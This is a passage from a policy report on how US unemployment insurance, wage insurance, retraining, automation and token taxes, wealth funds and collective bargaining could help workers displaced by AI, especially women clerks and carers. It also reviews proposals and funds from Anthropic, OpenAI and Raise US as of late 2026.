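Layoff notices also miss small layoffs and posts that employers leave unfilled. New York's legislature passed a broader bill in 2026, the AI Labor Information Act. It would require listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year how many people they had displaced because of AI, how many hours they had cut and how many posts they had chosen not to refill, as well as the jobs and hours that AI had added. In late August the bill's sponsors and several unions were still urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

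The New York bill would produce much better data than a checkbox, although employers would still decide what counts as "because of AI". It would publish results by industry, region and business size, but the sponsors' list of categories doesn't include sex, race or age. The published results might therefore show that insurers had stopped replacing clerks without showing that most of those clerks were women.

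### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance is the main source of income for Americans who lose a job. Each state runs its own scheme, and benefits replace on average about 40% of a recipient's previous weekly earnings, according to Fed Communities' *Why don't more out-of-work people receive unemployment insurance?*. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks. Some, including Florida and North Carolina, have cut this to 12.

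Most unemployed people receive no unemployment benefits. *Why Women Need a Stronger Unemployment Insurance System*, a report by the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for low-paid workers, found that 25% of unemployed women and 30% of unemployed men received benefits in the first half of 2025. Among unemployed people who had worked in the previous year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found lower rates but a similar gap in 2022, with 12.4% of women and 15.7% of men receiving benefits. Almost three-quarters of the people in that survey had not applied.

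The first obstacle to unemployment insurance is usually the earnings test. Claimants must have earned enough during a "base period", normally a year, and states set the test differently. In Minnesota, $3,500 over the base period is enough, while in Michigan a worker needs at least $3,919 in her best quarter and $5,879 in total (Cramer, Narayan and Nunn, 2026, *Varied unemployment insurance criteria make for uneven worker experiences*).

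A receptionist who works 18 hours a week at $15 an hour earns $3,510 a quarter and $14,040 a year. She qualifies for unemployment benefits in Minnesota but not in Michigan, because she doesn't earn $3,919 in any single quarter. A full-time worker who earned $4,000 in one quarter and $1,900 in the next would qualify in Michigan with less than half her annual income. Michigan's test depends on how concentrated earnings are as well as how large, which disadvantages people who work short, regular hours.

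Most states also ignore the latest earnings, because they count only the first four of the last five completed quarters. If a woman returns to work in January 2026 after two years of caring for her mother, and her employer dismisses her in June, the state counts only her earnings from 2025, when she had none. Many states let people in her position use a more recent period instead, which raises the share of unemployed people who receive benefits by about 5 percentage points.

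The second group of rules concerns the jobs a claimant is willing to take. In 2024, 23.6% of unemployed women were looking for part-time work, compared with 14.6% of unemployed men. Fourteen states required claimants to be available for full-time work, and most of the others accepted a part-time search only from people who had worked part-time before. In those states too, a full-time secretary who loses her job and now needs part-time work because of childcare can lose her claim. Minnesota and Wisconsin treat family obligations, such as caring for a relative, as a good reason to quit a job, while Michigan and the Dakotas do not.

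Race also affects who gets benefits. The original 1935 law excluded farm and domestic workers, who made up at least 60% of the Black workforce, according to the Economic Policy Institute. Today, Black workers are more likely to live in states with strict rules, which accounts for part of the racial gap in who gets benefits, Cramer and colleagues report. In 2025, the share of unemployed people receiving benefits ranged from 8% to 55% by state. Women who qualify receive less than men because benefits are based on past pay. Among people who received benefits in 2024, the median total for the year was $4,625 for men, $4,183 for women and $3,548 for Black women.

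One argument for strict rules is that benefits reduce the pressure to find work. *Optimal Unemployment Insurance Requirements* (de Souza and Luduvice, 2026) compared areas on either side of state borders and found that requirements for past earnings and for time in the job both lowered unemployment. The earnings requirement also reduced the share of people working part-time. That suggests it changes what jobs people take, and a mother who can't work longer hours may go without insurance. The evidence for shortening benefits is weaker. A research review by the Economic Policy Institute found that cuts in duration left fewer people covered without raising employment. The institute favours more generous benefits, but Cramer and colleagues also found that shorter time limits on benefits explain nearly half of the fall in eligibility since 2000.

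Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, published a bill in October 2026 that would rewrite many of these rules. The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would set a national minimum of 26 weeks and require every state to count the latest completed quarter for those who would otherwise fail the earnings test. Claimants could look for part-time work of 20 hours a week, or half their usual hours if that is less. For people who had taken unpaid leave to care for someone, states would look back at least another year. The bill would also raise payments, using the formula

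weekly benefit = 75% of earnings in the best quarter / 13

up to a state maximum of at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. A receptionist who had earned $760 a week would receive $570, compared with $304 at the current average rate of 40%.

The best-known part of the bill would extend benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5% (Blake 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). AI could displace many clerks without pushing unemployment that high. Even a loss of 2.2% of jobs, about the largest consistent with survey data, would raise an unemployment rate of 5% only to about 7%. The bill's looser eligibility rules for part-time workers and carers would matter more to a displaced secretary than the extra weeks, because the rules would apply at any level of unemployment.

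The bill also includes a "jobseeker's allowance" for people whom ordinary insurance misses. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) mentions gig workers. According to a 2025 summary from Senator Bennet's office, an earlier version also covered the self-employed and people entering the labour force for the first time, which could include graduates who can't find a first job.

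Some workers who are eligible for unemployment insurance don't claim it. *Understanding eligibility and take up in state unemployment insurance programs*, a working paper published by the Minneapolis Fed, reports that people who thought they qualified often didn't apply because they expected to find work soon, disliked the programme, found applying too much trouble or didn't know how to file.

Another proposal is a separate scheme for people displaced by AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* raises several concerns, including how to decide who is eligible and whether Congress would keep renewing the money. New York's empty checkboxes show how hard it is to decide eligibility. If a clerk could claim only when her employer blamed AI, her income would depend on a statement her employer has no duty to get right. Better general insurance would not require anyone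 to decide whether AI caused a job loss.

### Wage insurance

In the United States, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) paid for retraining and longer income support for people who lost jobs to imports or to production moving abroad. Officials investigated each case before approving a group of workers, and a clerk whose employer replaced her with software didn't qualify. The Labor Department stopped approving new groups in July 2022, when its legal authority lapsed.

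TAA also included wage insurance, which is a payment that covers part of the pay gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Workers aged 50 or over whose new job paid no more than $50,000 a year could receive

payment = half of (old pay − new pay), up to $10,000 over two years

A secretary whose pay fell from $45,000 to $33,000 would receive $6,000 of wage insurance in the first year, half of the $12,000 gap. In the second year she would receive $4,000, which would bring her to the $10,000 limit. Unemployment benefits stop when someone takes a job, but wage insurance starts then, so it rewards going back to work quickly.

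Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive used the age limit to test the scheme in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024). People who lose a job at 49 and at 51 are much alike, but only the older ones could get the payment. Eligible workers were more likely to be in work soon afterwards and earned more over the following years, mainly because they spent less time without a job. The scheme paid for itself, since people who return to work sooner pay more tax and draw fewer benefits.

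This is some of the strongest evidence for any of these policies, and it concerns older workers, who find it hardest to get another job. But most of them had worked in industries exposed to foreign trade, and other local employers were often still hiring for different kinds of work. Wage insurance pays only people who find a job, so it would do little for displaced clerks if there were few vacancies. It could also let employers offer lower pay to people they know will receive a top-up, particularly if the scheme were large.

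Carers would need different rules, because TAA's version required a full-time job, or at least 20 hours a week combined with approved training. A woman who moved from full-time office work to 18 hours in a shop would have received nothing, even if she had lost more income than someone who qualified. The payment also doesn't cover people who keep their jobs while their pay falls.

### Why most retraining disappoints

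Retraining is the remedy politicians agree on most easily. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) found that many recent bills in Congress were built around it. On average, retraining has poor results. Kenneth Fortson and colleagues randomly assigned people at public job centres to different levels of help in a large trial across 28 local areas, reported in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2017). Access to money for training didn't raise earnings over the following 30 months, but one-to-one help from staff did.

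Studies of training under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) have reached different results. An official evaluation in 2012 found that participants were earning less after four years than similar people who had claimed unemployment benefits. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) made a better comparison, using the fact that some TAA investigators approved more cases than others, so whether a group of workers got help depended partly on who handled its file. It found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers who were turned down. The yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the decade, either because skills went out of date or because other workers caught up.

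The averages combine courses with very different effects on earnings. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed displaced workers in Washington State who went to community college. A year of technical, maths or science courses raised long-term earnings by about 14% for men and 29% for women. Other courses raised them very little, if at all. *What Works?*, by David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber (2018), reviewed more than 200 studies of programmes for unemployed people. Average effects were close to zero at first, grew after two or three years, and were larger for women.

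People who have just lost a job rarely know which course will lead to work, and the American training system gives them little guidance. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) calls the system unresponsive to employers' needs and repeats a former labour secretary's description of it as "train-and-pray". Public money goes mainly to making college cheaper for young people, with much less going to practical training for adults.

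Programmes tied to one industry train people for an occupation in which local employers are hiring and paying well, and staff design the course with those employers. They test applicants for basic skills and motivation, teach a skill that leads to a recognised certificate, and help with problems such as transport and childcare. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed randomised trials of four such programmes. Earnings rose by more than 10%, and by about a third in the best cases, and the gains lasted. They came mostly from people getting into better-paid industries that had been closed to them, and less from higher employment.

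This helps explain why the successes are hard to copy. A programme that places 200 people a year with local hospitals can choose its trainees and rely on 200 vacancies. If it trained 5,000, it would have to accept people it now rejects, and the hospitals would not have jobs for many of its trainees. The cost per person ranged from about $5,000 in some of the trials to about $28,000 for Year Up, a programme for people in their late teens and twenties that combines classes with an internship.

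The trials also provide little evidence about clerks in their fifties, because the programmes mostly enrolled younger adults on low incomes. Screening could exclude people with disabilities or limited English, and full-time classes could exclude carers. Some of the occupations with the best results have also changed since the trials. Per Scholas, one of the most successful programmes, trained people for entry-level jobs in computer support, where AI can now answer many of the questions. Nursing and the building trades look safer, and Brookings recommends recruiting millions of people into them, but both involve physical work that a displaced secretary with a bad back cannot do.

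The Wyden bill would combine training with "transition wages" to support people displaced by technological change while they retrain. Blake reports that this could mean up to 26 extra weeks of payments, and also cites an account in the newspaper Roll Call of support lasting up to two years. That would make long courses affordable for people with no savings. Deciding who lost their job to technology would still be a problem, as it was with imports under TAA.

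### Taxing machines, or taxing work less

Tax law affects whether employers automate. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that American taxes take 25.5–33.5% of the return to labour. For equipment and software, the estimate was about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. Most of the difference comes from payroll and income taxes on wages, and from rules that let firms deduct the cost of equipment quickly.

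In a simplified example, taxes add 28% to the cost of a worker and 5% to the cost of a machine. A clerk who costs $50,000 before tax then costs $64,000, while a system that costs $60,000 before tax costs $63,000. The employer buys the system even though it uses $10,000 more of the economy's resources. Tax differences like this can also lead to so-so technologies, which lower wages without adding much output.

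Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculated that the best possible tax system would raise employment by about 4% and the labour share by about 0.8 percentage points. These figures come from a model and depend on how easily firms can replace workers with machines. Cutting payroll taxes would also reduce funding for Social Security and Medicare. But it is hard to dispute that the US taxes labour more heavily than equipment, and the gap has probably grown because Congress made the immediate deduction for new equipment permanent in 2025.

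The economists who have studied a tax on robots mostly favour a small or temporary one. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimate that the best rate is between 1% and 3.7%. A higher tax would protect more of the workers who compete with robots, but it would waste more output, and governments can already redistribute through income tax. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles conclude in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* that the tax should last only until workers who are too old to change occupation have retired. *Inefficient Automation*, by Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, argues that slowing automation can be worthwhile even for a government that doesn't care about inequality, because displaced workers often can't borrow to get through the years it takes to recover.

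These arguments fit clerical work quite well. Many secretaries are over 50 and have few savings, while younger women can still choose other careers, so slower automation would mostly help the people who can't adjust. But the models were built around machines that do routine work, and nobody has estimated a best rate for generative AI with comparable data.

Taxing AI is harder than taxing robots, because a firm can use AI without owning anything an inspector could count. One suggestion is a token tax. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced in August 2026, would tax large AI companies on the value of the tokens they sell or their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Casar's office, explains that the rate would rise with unemployment. The money would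 pay for public jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

A token tax would fall equally on AI that replaces people and AI that helps them, so it would raise the price of live captions for a deaf employee as well as the price of a voice agent that takes over a switchboard. Tokens are also a poor unit, since different models split the same text differently and the price of a token can fall quickly. Casar's alternative of taxing revenue deals with part of this. Companies could also try to avoid the tax by running models on their own computers. The bill would tax those that use freely available models to cut workforce costs, but that again requires proving why a job disappeared.

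A more general objection to robot taxes comes from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that a government able to tax people's spending freely should avoid taxing what firms use in production, because such taxes make the whole economy less efficient. The case for a small robot tax depends on the fact that real governments can't tax so freely.

A token tax would probably save few jobs where AI is very cheap. If a receptionist costs $40,000 a year and a voice agent costs $5,000, a 20% tax raises the agent's price to only $6,000. Making their costs equal would take a 700% tax. If the agent costs $38,000, a 10% tax is enough to keep the receptionist in work. A modest tax would therefore mainly stop the automation that benefits the economy least. That is useful, but the tax's larger effect would be to raise money.

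Wyden has proposed taxing data centres instead of AI tokens, and ending some of the centres' tax breaks. Data centres are easier to locate than tokens, but the tax would cover all their uses, including those unrelated to AI, and companies could build new ones abroad.

### Wealth funds and cash payments

If AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital, governments could spread ownership through a public wealth fund that holds shares, perhaps in AI companies, and pays everyone a dividend. OpenAI and Anthropic have both discussed versions of this. Alaska has done something similar with oil money since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with similar states and found that the dividend, typically between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, didn't reduce employment, but part-time work increased by 1.8 percentage points.

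Larger payments reduced work slightly in a trial that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to fund. For three years, 1,000 Americans on low incomes received $1,000 a month and 2,000 others received $50. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) found that the first group worked a little over an hour less a week than the second, and were about 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. The participants were aged 21 to 40 and knew that the money would stop, so the trial can't show how a 55-year-old former clerk would use a payment for life.

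The main difficulty is cost. Paying $1,000 a month to roughly 265 million American adults would take about $3.2 trillion a year. A fund that earned 4% after inflation would need about $6.6 trillion to pay each of them just $1,000 a year. These sums would be easier to raise if AI made the country much richer, but a fund built up slowly would do little for people who lose their jobs while it grows.

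Universal cash payments reach groups that other policies miss, including carers, informal workers and people who have never had a job, because eligibility doesn't depend on past earnings or the cause of a layoff. But a payment limited to citizens would leave out many migrants, and disabled people on means-tested benefits could lose a dollar of support for each dollar they received unless the law exempted the payment. A universal payment also gives a secretary who lost her job to automation the same amount as the executive who automated it.

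### Bargaining over the technology

Unions can negotiate over automation before it happens. A well-known example is the agreement Hollywood screenwriters won in 2023 after a strike of almost five months. AI can't count as a writer, and text it produces can't reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios can't make writers use AI, and must tell them if any material they are given came from AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees.

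A contract that year between Las Vegas hotels and the Culinary Union, many of whose members are immigrant women, is closer to the situation of most service workers. Workers who lose their jobs to new technology get $2,000 in severance pay for each year they have worked. The hotels can still automate, but replacing long-serving staff costs them more.

Nobody has measured what such clauses do to jobs or pay. The best indirect evidence is from Germany, where factory job losses to robots were smaller in areas with stronger unions. An employer could respond to an expensive contract by opening its next office somewhere without a union.

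The bigger weakness of union contracts is that they cover few workers. Just under 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and Brookings found that the more exposed an occupation is to AI, the less likely its workers are to be members. Government clerks are more likely to be in unions than clerks in private firms, but contractors and call-centre staff abroad have no say in an American contract.

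Some states have protected particular jobs by law instead. In 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. Several states require a person to make certain sensitive decisions, such as whether an insurer will pay for treatment. Brookings classes these laws as "brakes" on automation, though some are mainly meant to protect patients and students. These laws favour licensed professionals. No comparable law requires a clinic to have a person answer its telephone, and one would be hard to justify on safety grounds.

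### Federal bills in December 2026

None of the main federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. Wyden's bill has three Democratic co-sponsors, including Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, but none from the Republicans, who control the committee that would consider it. Casar's token tax also has only Democratic sponsors. In September Senator Chris Van Hollen, another Democrat, introduced the Ready to Work Act, which would create paid jobs for the 2 million long-term unemployed Americans (Brown 2026, *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers*). Like better unemployment insurance, the act would help people regardless of why they lost their jobs, but they would have to be out of work for months first.

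Requiring disclosure of AI-related layoffs has support from both parties. Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in the Senate in 2025, and a bipartisan group brought a version to the House in June 2026. The bill would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with its estimates of the share of layoffs due to AI, also has sponsors from both parties, but labour groups oppose it. Much of the dispute concerns its limits on state laws about how companies develop AI. Fisher Phillips expected it to make little progress before 2027. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

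| Instrument | Best evidence | Who is left out | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Longer notice led to better-paid jobs in Sweden | Staff in small firms and small layoffs, freelancers | In force, 60 days under federal law |
| AI disclosure | No employer cited AI in New York's first year | People never hired, staff who keep their jobs on lower pay | Law in New York, Connecticut and California; federal bills pending |
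| Unemployment insurance | Income for those covered; shorter limits cut coverage without raising employment | Many part-time workers, carers and new entrants | In force; Wyden's reforms in draft |
| Wage insurance | Faster return to work, higher earnings, paid for itself | Under-50s, people without a new job, many part-time workers | Closed to new groups of workers since 2022 |
| General retraining | Little or no average gain over 30 months; technical courses did better | Older workers, people who can't afford time without pay | In force |
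| Industry-based training | Lasting earnings gains in randomised trials | Applicants who fail screening, places with few vacancies | Small local programmes |
| Taxes on automation or tokens | Models support a low or temporary robot tax; no trial of a token tax | Depends on how the government spends the money | Federal bills pending |
| Wealth fund or cash payments | Little or no fall in work in Alaska and a three-year trial | Possibly migrants; disabled people could lose benefits | Alaska's dividend and local trials |
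| Collective bargaining | Fewer factory jobs lost to robots in strongly unionised German areas | About 94% of private-sector workers | A few contracts |

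## What AI companies have proposed and funded

AI developers have published ideas for helping people who lose work or pay to AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone furthest, as both have raised the possibility of taxing firms like themselves and have helped to fund research and pilot programmes. They present most of the larger measures as options for governments, and they have said little about the women who hold most of the clerical jobs at risk.

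### What executives expect

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, repeated his prediction that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years (Fortune, 2026). He had been more tentative at a Washington event in September 2025, saying that nobody could be sure but that the outcome was likely enough to justify a warning (Axios, *Washington's next big debate*). He also suspected that the government would have to support people during the transition, and added that "maybe you might want to tax the AI companies".

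The job losses measured so far are much smaller than Amodei forecast, even among young workers in highly exposed jobs, and AI probably explains only part of them. But the period his forecast covers won't end for years.

OpenAI (2025) has been less dramatic, but it conceded in a workforce plan that some jobs would disappear and reported that its models already matched or beat human professionals on about half of a set of real work tasks. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, a study for OpenAI, Richmond (2026) sorted American jobs by whether AI can do much of the work, whether a person must still be involved, and whether customers would buy much more if the work became cheaper. Richmond classed about 18% of jobs, or 27 million, as at higher risk of automation in the short term, and another 24% as belonging to occupations that might employ fewer people.

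Richmond used an OpenAI model to estimate how customers would respond, and warns that the categories are not forecasts of job losses. Between early 2024 and early 2026, unemployment rose by 0.3 percentage points among people in the high-risk jobs and by 0.6 points among those in the jobs Richmond expected to change least.

Leaders of the other large companies mostly predict that AI will make people more productive in jobs they keep. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia told a conference in May 2025 that people would lose their jobs to others who use AI, not to AI itself. A month later Sundar Pichai of Google said he expected to employ more engineers in 2026 because AI let the company do more. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that July that he wanted AI to help people pursue their own goals, and criticised developers who hope to automate all valuable work. Microsoft is training its junior lawyers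 in several parts of the organisation so that it can move them as their work changes. Its president, Brad Smith, thinks the company could do this with almost any job, according to The Star's *Big companies aim to ease AI transition for American workers*.

Some of these companies have also cut staff. Brookings reports that Meta laid off 700 people in March 2026 and another 8,000 in May, and that it attributed the May cuts to a pivot to AI. A company can cut jobs to pay for AI even if AI does none of the work of the people laid off, so the layoffs don't prove that Zuckerberg's optimism about the technology is wrong.

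Even if Huang is right, women could lose out, because they use AI less at work than men do. He also leaves out clerks whose employers buy AI agents to do their whole job.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In June 2026 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework*, which covers the United States and AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year. Anthropic (2026) sorts its proposals by how high unemployment rises.

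| Unemployment | Measures Anthropic supports | Measures it only lists as candidates |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all working-age adults, wage insurance, industry-based training, tax credits for firms that redeploy staff, easier entry to licensed occupations | None |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits with an automatic trigger, extra help for hard-hit industries, payments to people who have run out of benefits or can't find a first job, rules on the pace of displacement | None |
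| Above historical peaks | Longer and broader versions of existing support, public money for jobs that rely on human contact | Higher capital gains tax, consumption taxes, levies on AI use, basic income, public wealth funds |

Anthropic also wants some measures whatever happens, including modern computer systems for unemployment insurance and a small government unit to track AI's effects. It supports requiring AI developers and other firms to report how people use AI and how it affects their workforces. Such a law would apply to Anthropic immediately, but complying would cost it little because it already publishes data on how people use Claude.

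The main proposal for the 5% scenario is the investment accounts. The federal government already opens accounts for newborn children, and Anthropic would extend them to adults, starting with young people entering work and workers in the most exposed jobs. AI companies' shares could help fund them. An account that starts with $1,000 and earns 5% a year holds about $1,630 after ten years, which would not replace much lost pay. Anthropic acknowledges the accounts would not cushion near-term job losses, and says they must start early because they grow slowly.

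Rules on the pace of displacement would probably cost Anthropic more, since they could reduce its sales to employers. The company would support them only once unemployment reached the second scenario, and only if they applied to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its customers to competitors. Requiring the rules to cover every firm is reasonable, since a clinic that couldn't buy a voice agent from Anthropic could buy one elsewhere. But this competition is also a reason to pass the law before unemployment rises, while firms still have time to plan for it.

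The unemployment rate is a poor trigger for more help for clerical workers. If all 6.1 million Americans in occupations with high exposure and low adaptive capacity, most of them women, lost their jobs and found no others, an unemployment rate of 5% would rise to about 8.6%, still short of the second scenario. If a third of them stopped looking for work, the rate would be about 7.5%, because official figures wouldn't count them as unemployed. Anthropic also recommends watching labour force participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share, but it sets no level at which any of them would trigger more help.

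Graduates who can't find a first job would also have to wait for monthly payments, which Anthropic's framework proposes only for its 10% scenario. Yet the framework opens with evidence that employment is already growing more slowly for entry-level workers in exposed jobs.

Anthropic is most cautious about taxes. It lists several, including levies on tokens, computing power or AI revenue, but writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for its third scenario. It gives no unemployment rate at which that scenario would begin. For reference, American unemployment reached nearly 15% in April 2020 and about 25% in the Great Depression.

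Amodei has gone further than his company. In January 2026 he argued for higher taxes on the rich and warned billionaires that if they didn't support a well-designed tax, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob". Anthropic was then losing money and expected to break even by the end of 2028, so a tax on its profits would have raised nothing at first. In an essay that June, he suggested that if AI lowers demand for labour more permanently, taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a basic income, according to Fortune (2026).

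### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI had published its ideas two months earlier, in April, and described them as "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* gives the fullest account of them.

OpenAI suggests higher tax rates on the capital gains of the richest, corporate taxes on lasting profits from AI, and taxes "related to automated labor". Companies that keep and train workers would receive incentives linked to wages. According to Sherwood News, OpenAI is worried about the funding of programmes such as Social Security, which depend on contributions from workers. When an insurer replaces a clerk on $45,000 a year with software, Social Security and Medicare lose about $6,900 a year in payroll taxes (15.3% of her pay).

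OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns to every citizen, but it leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out the funding. Senator Bernie Sanders would pay for his fund with a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, Common Dreams reports. For a company worth $1 trillion, that would be about $500 billion. The two funds could look much the same to a citizen receiving a dividend, but they could cost OpenAI's shareholders very different amounts.

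OpenAI also wants employers and unions to test a 32-hour week at full pay and make it permanent if output does not fall. Under its proposals, workers would have a formal say in how their employer uses AI, and firms that save money with AI would put more into pensions, healthcare and childcare. People who lose their jobs would get more flexible unemployment benefits, quick cash payments and training vouchers. This support would start automatically when certain indicators crossed set thresholds and end when conditions improved.

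By September OpenAI was emphasising AI's use in starting and running businesses. *The Participation Economy* (2026), its paper for ministers of the G20 group of large economies, argues that people with AI agents could do work that once took a team or a good deal of capital. OpenAI estimates that at least 4 million Americans are running, starting or planning a business with ChatGPT's help. The paper asks governments to provide cheap access to AI, training and support for new firms, and describes the April proposals as "exploratory options" that the public may reject.

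OpenAI also warns in the September paper that if AI is scarce or expensive, society will ration it and leave valuable work undone. This is an argument against a token tax, although OpenAI doesn't mention one. OpenAI published the paper a few days after Representative Casar introduced his bill to tax tokens.

### Raise US and the companies' funds

The largest joint effort is the nonprofit Raise US. Gina Raimondo, a Democratic former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor of Indiana, launched it on 25 June 2026. Its main partners are Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. Bank of America, General Motors, IBM and several charitable foundations also support it. The organisers hope to raise $1 billion over several years and had secured more than half by the launch, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo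 and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026).

Most of the money will go to pilot programmes, beginning in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Raise US plans to expand apprenticeships in sectors such as healthcare and manufacturing and to help employers retrain staff they might otherwise dismiss. It will also work with academic researchers to test wage insurance and short-time compensation, which replaces part of the lost pay when an employer cuts people's hours instead of laying them off.

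These sums can pay for experiments but are too small to fund a safety net. If Raise US spent $500 million on wage insurance, paying each person the $10,000 maximum under Trade Adjustment Assistance, it could support 50,000 people, less than 1% of the Americans displaced between 2023 and 2025. A good pilot could still be valuable, particularly if it included clerks under 50 or part-time workers, whom the earlier American scheme mostly excluded.

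Many of Raise US's backers are cutting jobs. IBM and Workday, both members, have cited AI as a reason for deep cuts, as have Meta and Oracle, which are not members. Raise US could shield companies from criticism while they resist firm measures of their effect on jobs, according to a Fortune commentary (2026). The organisers have tried to limit corporate influence by keeping company money out of the policy lab, which will design proposals for governments. The advisory board includes Liz Shuler, who leads the AFL-CIO union federation, and Ai-jen Poo of the National Domestic Workers Alliance, alongside the head of the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives.

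Google pays for a separate commission on AI and work, which Raimondo co-chairs. Two Washington think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute, run it. Harry Holzer, a member, told The New York Times that the commission would not hesitate to discuss raising money from AI companies, perhaps by taxing excess profits.

Anthropic says it has committed $200 million to outside research that will test measures in its framework and explore other open questions. According to its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it has promised another $150 million for Claude Corps, a fellowship for people early in their careers. Its partner in the fellowship, CodePath, helps low-income and first-generation college students find technology jobs. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) argues that governments should do their own research on AI's harms and benefits instead of leaving it to the companies.

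The OpenAI Foundation has committed an initial $250 million to three areas, which Siddarth and Zaremba list in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* as better measurement of AI's effects, help for displaced workers and new ways of sharing wealth. They are doubtful about traditional retraining and mention expanded wage insurance. OpenAI itself offers researchers grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. Microsoft's Elevate programme, announced in July 2025, promises schools, colleges and nonprofits more than $4 billion over five years, part of it as the company's own AI and cloud services.

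### What the companies have committed to

The companies' proposals would do little for workers unless someone were obliged to carry them out and pay for them.

| Proposal or fund | Binding? | Who pays | What triggers it | Backs a named jobs bill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 5% scenario | Only if governments legislate | Mostly government, possibly AI companies' shares for the accounts | Nothing, it could start now | No |
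| Anthropic, 10% scenario | Only if governments legislate | Government, and firms through limits on displacement | Unemployment of about 10% | No |
| Anthropic, highest unemployment | No, taxes are only candidates | Undecided | Unemployment above past peaks | No |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | No, ideas for discussion | Investors and firms through taxes; wealth fund undecided | Set indicators for emergency help | None in the published accounts |
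| Raise US | Voluntary pledges | Companies and philanthropies | Already under way | Not a legislative proposal |
| Anthropic's and the OpenAI Foundation's funds | Voluntary pledges | Anthropic; the OpenAI Foundation | Already under way | Not a legislative proposal |

Several bills in Congress are similar to these ideas. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require some of the reporting that Anthropic wants. It was already before the Senate when Anthropic published its framework, but Anthropic doesn't mention it there. Senator Wyden's later bill would extend unemployment benefits at a jobless rate of 8.5%, sooner than in Anthropic's second scenario. Casar's token tax would pay for child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*), and OpenAI also hopes to see more jobs in both.

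Anthropic does take detailed legislation to Congress on subjects other than jobs. A draft bill on AI model safety that it had been circulating there leaked in October 2026, and the company promised to revise it after safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

### Women, clerks and carers

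Anthropic never mentions women in its framework and doesn't discuss race, disability or migration. Some of its measures would still help women. For the third scenario, it suggests moving unemployment benefits towards the same amount for everyone, which would favour women because current benefits depend on past pay, and women tend to earn less. It would also extend help to people who are underemployed or never qualified for unemployment insurance, including many part-time workers and carers. Anthropic would start now on making licensed occupations easier to enter, which might let a former secretary qualify for a new job sooner.

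OpenAI says more about care. TechRadar's *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week* describes its plan to expand the "care and connection economy" so that displaced workers can move into childcare, elder care, education and health. Women's jobs are already growing in these fields, but many care jobs pay less than office work and some require heavy lifting. OpenAI also suggests a "family benefit", which would treat caring as economically valuable and could be combined with part-time work. Of all the companies' proposals, this would do the most for women who leave paid work to look after someone, but OpenAI presents it as an idea and has not costed it.

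In its September paper, OpenAI suggests that agents could help disabled people and carers work more flexibly. It also estimates, from users' first names, that women send 53% of ChatGPT messages, but this doesn't show whether those women earn more or keep their jobs. Siddarth and Zaremba want AI to work well for the "people least served by existing systems", and call for better employment data that researchers can break down by demographic group where appropriate. If the Foundation funds this data, it would be easier to see what happens to displaced clerks.

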